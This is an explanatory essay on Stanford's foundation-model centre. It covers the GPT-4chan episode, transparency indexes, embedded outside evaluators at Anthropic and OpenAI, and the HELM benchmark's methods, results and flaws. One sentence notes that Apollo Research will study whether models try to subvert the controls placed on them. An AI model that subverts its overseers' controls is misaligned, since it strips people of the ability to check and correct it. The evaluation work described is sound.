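A few weeks later, Liang and Reich tried to enforce a norm without a board. Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, had fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model from EleutherAI, on more than 130 million posts from 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" forum, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. He then used the model, called GPT-4chan, to post more than 30,000 messages on 4chan without identifying it as a bot.

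Liang and Reich led a public statement condemning the deployment, and it had 360 signatures by July 5, 2022. The signatories included the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI, DeepMind, Meta and other companies. They granted that someone might reasonably train a model on toxic speech, for example to detect it. They objected to deploying the bot deceptively among real people, and said Kilcher "undermines the responsible practice of AI science", as AI Business reported in *AI community condemns YouTuber’s language model prank*. Kilcher called it a prank and asked one critic for a concrete instance of harm.

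The statement showed that employees of rival companies could agree on a norm, at least in an easy case. It came too late to prevent anything, and the proposed board would not have helped, because EleutherAI had already put GPT-J online for anyone to use and the board would not have reviewed Kilcher's deployment of a model. Hugging Face, which hosted GPT-4chan, had more power than the signatories because it could block downloads. It did so, but only after more than 1,000 downloads, according to Fortune (2022).

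### What came instead of the board

There is no public record of the board being set up. According to Potts in *Percy Liang on CRFM's first and next 30 years*, it was still a proposal in the summer of 2022, and the center was concentrating on benchmarks. OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs had meanwhile written their own best practices for deploying language models. Potts and Liang welcomed these but noted that they left open who would decide what counted as misuse. Stanford HAI (2023) later advised the US government to monitor the supply chain of foundation models, invest in public evaluations and encourage research on guardrails for open models, but its recommendations did not include a review board.

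In October 2023, members of the center and colleagues at other universities also tried publicity, publishing the first Foundation Model Transparency Index. It scores companies on 100 questions about what they disclose, including the data and labour behind their models. The average score was 37 out of 100. It rose to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. The 2025 edition had revised questions and some new companies, so the fall may partly reflect a harder test. Although the index can embarrass a secretive company, it doesn't give researchers access to the company's models.

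In 2026 two companies gave selected outsiders much more access. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

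OpenAI followed on November 16 with a pilot program for four organizations, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with a defined task (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on them (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outsiders "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

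In both cases the company chooses the researchers. Anthropic wants expert evaluators who own none of its shares and do not depend on it financially. OpenAI's arrangement with Goodfire is less independent, because Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compared the arrangement to contract work. Liang and colleagues had wanted a route for researchers whom the developer did not already know and trust. The new agreements would not help the student studying memorization, because they are for organizations the companies picked. But the evaluators can see information the board might never have obtained, such as records of how models behave inside the company.

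Both companies can also redact what the evaluators write. According to terms that Mowshowitz quoted, OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research cannot publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research can say so.

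Anthropic used its right to redact almost at once. On November 5 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR disclosed this and described the important evidence it had to leave out, so readers know roughly what is missing but cannot check it. Liang and colleagues had relied on a similar safeguard in 2022, when they proposed that a developer could overrule the board as long as it did so openly.

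## How did HELM test language models, and what did it find?

In November 2022 the center released its benchmark HELM, short for Holistic Evaluation of Language Models. A team of 50 had worked on it for a year, according to the center's launch post, *Language Models are Changing AI*, by Bommasani, Liang and Lee.

Before HELM, developers chose their own tests, so their scores were hard to compare. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), Liang, Bommasani and colleagues chose 16 core scenarios (uses they wanted to test) and searched earlier papers for results. On average, they found results for a model on only 17.9% of the scenarios. The papers that introduced Google's T5 and a 52-billion-parameter model from Anthropic had no tests in common. For several other models, including Yandex's YaLM, they found no public results.

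Even when models had taken the same test, comparing their scores could be misleading. For HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short passage, researchers had fine-tuned T5 before testing it but had only prompted GPT-3.

The center's 2021 report had explained in section 4.4 why foundation models are hard to evaluate. Researchers usually test a system on the task they built it for, but a foundation model has no particular task until someone adapts it. Its score then depends partly on the adaptation, so a fair comparison has to account for the data and computing power used to adapt each model. The section also called for tests of the foundation model itself and for measures beyond accuracy, such as fairness and environmental cost. HELM was the center's attempt to do much of this.

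### What the center chose to test

Earlier benchmarks were mostly collections of datasets. For HELM, Liang and colleagues first classified everything they might test, then chose part of it. They defined each scenario by its task, kind of text and language, for example answering questions about clinical notes in English. To list the qualities people want in a model, they went through the topics of AI conferences, which ranged from accuracy to privacy and emotional intelligence. They kept only the qualities they could measure by sending a model text and reading its output, because companies rarely allowed more access than that. This ruled out interpretability, which requires looking inside the model.

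HELM's map of possible tests let readers see what it had left out, including medical, financial and educational text and every language except English. The map itself was also incomplete. Liang and colleagues took its tasks from the topics of a language research conference, and they admitted that companies were already selling uses, such as writing advertisements, that researchers had hardly studied. HELM also left conversation to a separate project, and it came out two weeks before OpenAI released its chatbot, ChatGPT.

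Nine of the 16 core scenarios involve answering questions, two involve ranking search results, and two involve summarizing news. The other three involve judging film reviews, detecting toxic comments, and sorting miscellaneous texts such as bank customers' queries. Each scenario has seven metrics: accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity, and efficiency. Earlier benchmarks had usually measured toxicity and accuracy on separate datasets, which made it hard to see whether a model was both accurate and toxic in the same use.

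The scenarios and metrics form 112 pairs, of which the team measured 98. Most of the other 14 would have made no sense to measure. For example, a model that only picks a multiple-choice answer writes nothing that could be toxic. Another 26 scenarios target particular skills and risks, including reasoning, disinformation and the copying of copyrighted books.

The team tested 30 models from 12 organizations. Ten of the models were open, 17 were limited-access and 3 were closed. Each model got the same prompts, normally with five worked examples. HELM raised coverage of the core scenarios from 17.9% to 96%, and technical problems prevented the rest. Google's PaLM and DeepMind's Gopher were absent because the center had no access to them. Its May proposal for a review board was meant to address this lack of access.

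### From one question to a set of scores

One core scenario, MMLU, contains exam questions in 57 subjects. In one anatomy question, the model must choose the term for the body's ability to maintain its normal state from (A) anabolism, (B) catabolism, (C) tolerance and (D) homeostasis, the correct answer. The prompt begins with a line introducing multiple-choice questions about anatomy, followed by example questions with their correct letters, then the new question and the word "Answer:". The software limits the model's output to one token, a word or part of a word, so a model that follows the format gives only a letter.

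The software repeats this for the other questions and calculates the scores. In an illustration by Liang and colleagues, a model gets 57.1% of the questions right. Its score falls to 55.1% on the robustness test and 52.4% on the fairness test, and its calibration error is 0.221.

Calibration concerns the probability a model assigns to its chosen answer, which serves as its confidence. If a well-calibrated model gives 1,000 answers with 70% confidence, about 700 of them are right. To measure the error, the team sorted a model's answers by confidence into ten equal bins and compared confidence with accuracy in each:

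calibration error = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a model's answers are sorted by confidence into two bins. The first holds 60% of the answers, with a confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.7. The second holds the other 40%, with a confidence of 0.6 and an accuracy of 0.5. The calibration error is the gap between confidence and accuracy, averaged over all the answers, which here is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.16. Someone using the model's confidence to decide which answers to check by hand would want this error to be low.

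To measure robustness, the software alters each question without changing its meaning, for example by adding typos or removing capital letters. It then counts the model's worst result on any version:

robustness = average over questions of (lowest score on any version of the question)

When answers are simply right or wrong, the model gets credit for robustness only if it answers every version of a question correctly. The original counts as a version, so robustness can never be higher than accuracy, but it can be much lower. A model might get 70% of the questions right in each version but score only 50% for robustness, because different changes made it fail on different questions.

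The main fairness test worked the same way, except that the software rewrote questions in African American English or changed the race or gender of the people in them. The team also compared accuracy between social groups where a dataset identified them.

HELM measures bias in the text a model writes. If the output contains five male words and two female ones, its gender bias is 5/7 − 1/2, or 0.214. For race, the software counts surnames from lists for White, Hispanic and Asian people. It has no list for Black people, which is a serious gap in a measure of racial bias.

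### What the models scored

The team ran 4,939 evaluations, each testing one model on one scenario. Running the commercial models cost about $38,000, and running the open ones took about 19,500 hours of GPU time.

OpenAI's text-davinci-002 was the most accurate model and won more than 90% of its head-to-head comparisons. TNLG v2, a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and Nvidia, came second, and Anthropic's model came third with only 52 billion parameters. Both text-davinci-002 and Anthropic's model had undergone instruction tuning, which is further training, often with human feedback, that makes a model follow instructions. Liang and colleagues counted no other instruction-tuned models in the test except some smaller ones from OpenAI.

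"Holistic Evaluation of Language Models" concluded that instruction tuning could make up for a large difference in size. The inference was reasonable but rested on few cases. The models also differed in their training data, and neither company had published how it did the tuning. Size still seemed to help models recall facts. When models had to answer questions from Google searches without looking anything up, the larger TNLG v2 scored 38.5% and Anthropic's model 28.7%.

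Open models trailed the rest, though the best one was usually within five points of the best non-open model. The gap was larger for ranking search results and on tests that required a lot of knowledge. The full gap was probably wider, since HELM did not test the closed models PaLM and Gopher. Open models were still behind in December 2026, when Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best one, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

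Accurate models also tended to do well on robustness and fairness. This is partly due to the scoring, since a model that fails the original question cannot get credit for the altered versions. There were exceptions, such as TNLG v2, whose accuracy on questions about books and film scripts fell from 72.6% to 38.9% when the software altered the input.

Automatic changes could also make a model look more robust than it was. GLM, an open model from Tsinghua University, judged 95.6% of film reviews correctly, and its accuracy fell only 1.7 percentage points when software altered them. Its accuracy dropped to 86.9% when people rewrote reviews so that the right answer changed. Some of its correct answers may have depended on irrelevant words.

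Across model families, how well a model predicted text was a poor guide to its accuracy on the core scenarios. Within a family, larger models were reliably more accurate. The team measured text prediction in bits per byte, roughly how much information someone would need to reconstruct a text with the help of the model's predictions, so a lower number is better. The comparison was imperfect because some of the models had trained on The Pile, the collection of text used for the test.

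In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders suggested using perplexity, a similar measure, to define limits on how capable AI may become. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic disagreed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Anthropic, December 2026), arguing that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Text prediction can still show that a model handles some kinds of English better than others. OPT, an open model from Meta, predicted tweets in White English better than tweets in African American English, needing 1.506 bits per byte for the former and 2.114 for the latter.

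The targeted scenarios showed a link between ability and harm. In one, models read an ambiguous story about people from different social groups and were asked who did something. The correct answer was that they could not tell. The three most accurate models were the only ones whose errors tended to match common social prejudices. In another scenario, the OpenAI and Anthropic models wrote convincing headlines for false claims about Covid-19 and climate change. They were less consistent at writing messages that urged particular groups to act, for example by not voting. Crowd workers judged the writing and may have missed faults that a disinformation expert would notice.

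People also preferred the models' summaries to the reference summaries in the datasets. Because the standard automatic tests of summarization reward similarity to the reference, a model can score lower for writing a better summary.

### Was the comparison really standard?

Liang and colleagues wanted to compare models under the same conditions, but their results depended heavily on which conditions they chose. OPT scored 79.1% on HellaSwag when the software presented each possible ending separately and compared the probabilities the model gave them. It scored 30.2%, little better than guessing, when the endings appeared together, as in a multiple-choice exam. The exam version also included five worked examples, which the other version lacked, so the layout may not explain the whole difference.

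The best format also varied by model. OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, gave these results:

| Format | OPT | Anthropic's model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Separate answers, adjusted for how likely each is without the question | 58.6% | 55.8% |
| Separate answers, unadjusted | 44.6% | 44.4% |
| All answers together | 30.9% | 69.6% |

OPT is slightly ahead of Anthropic's model in the first row and almost 39 points behind it in the last. If each model gets its best format, Anthropic's leads by 11 points. All three comparisons are defensible, but they support different conclusions about how far apart the models are.

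Small changes in a prompt's wording also affected scores. On one question-answering test, Anthropic's model scored 67.3% with a prompt that lowered the score of BLOOM, BigScience's open model, from about 60% to 8.5%.

In the launch post, Bommasani and colleagues cited this sensitivity as a reason for controlled tests. If each developer chooses its own prompt, nobody can tell whether a high score reflects a better model or a better prompt. The team used simple prompts because they thought models should respond to ordinary language without special wording. They conceded that the format results raised "fundamental questions" about fair comparison, and recommended that developers state how others should test their models.

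Their reply is a good reason to use the same prompt for every model, but not a reason to choose any particular prompt. The HELM scores are best read as results for a model with a particular prompt, and small differences in rank deserve little weight. The center did publish the prompts and the models' outputs, so readers could check the results.

### Four weaknesses

Some models may have seen the test questions and answers during training, which would make the comparison unfair even though HELM gave every model the same questions. Most developers had not released their training data, so Liang and colleagues could only flag the cases they knew about. They acknowledged that they did not know how far this contamination undermined their results.

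Testing only in English also affected the rankings. YaLM won fewer than a quarter of its accuracy comparisons despite having 100 billion parameters, perhaps because Yandex had trained it heavily on Russian. That result would have been little help to a company choosing a model for Russian text.

The team measured toxicity with Perspective, a Google tool that estimates how likely people are to find a text toxic. They chose it because other researchers had studied its faults thoroughly. But Google keeps retraining Perspective, so the same text can get a different score later. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) rescored the HELM models with a newer version and got a different ranking. This is a particular problem for a benchmark that keeps adding models, because older models may have been scored with an older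 version.

The overall rankings were also fragile because adding new models could reverse the order of existing ones. A model's score was the share of rivals it beat, averaged across scenarios. Suppose model A beats model B in the first two of three scenarios and loses to it in the third. A scores 0.67 and B scores 0.33. Now add models C and D, which rank below both A and B in the first two scenarios but between B and A in the third. A still scores 0.67, because it beats all three rivals in the first two scenarios and none in the third. B beats two of its three rivals in the first two scenarios and all three in the third, so its score rises to 0.78 and it overtakes A, even though neither model's answers have changed.

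People want to know which model is best, but HELM's ranking by the share of rivals each model beat was a poor way to tell them. In *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models*, Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) reported that removing a low-ranked model could change the leader. They also found that a fraction of the test questions was often enough to reproduce the ranking, which could reduce the computation needed by a factor of 100 or more. Liang and colleagues had been wary of reducing their results to a single number, since a phone company may care most about speed and a hospital about calibration.

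### Money, computing power and later versions

The center depended on the companies whose models it was testing. Google helped pay for HELM through a partnership with Stanford HAI, and Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic organization founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, also gave money. OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs provided free credits, while Anthropic and Microsoft gave access to closed models. A company that disliked its results could have refused access the next time, but there is no sign that this support improved any company's score. Google's T5 and UL2 did worse than chance on film reviews.

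A start-up called Together provided the computing infrastructure for all the open models. Liang had co-founded it that year with Chris Ré and Ce Zhang, who also co-wrote the HELM paper. The paper thanked Together in its acknowledgements but did not mention these roles there. Together runs open models for customers, so it stood to gain from interest in them. Readers should have been told about the connection, even though the results were not favorable to open models.

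The center later built HELM leaderboards for image generators, medical uses and safety, among others. In 2025, the center ranked models on HELM Capabilities by their average score instead of the share of other models they outscored.

Liang and colleagues intended HELM to be a "living benchmark", with new models and tests added continually. That ended on June 1, 2026, when HELM went into maintenance mode. Under its *Maintenance Mode Policy*, the leaderboards stay online but get no new results, and volunteers maintain the code when they have time. Tests may stop working as companies change their interfaces or withdraw models. OpenAI withdrew text-davinci-002, the most accurate model HELM tested in 2022, in January 2024, so nobody outside the company can rerun HELM's tests on it.
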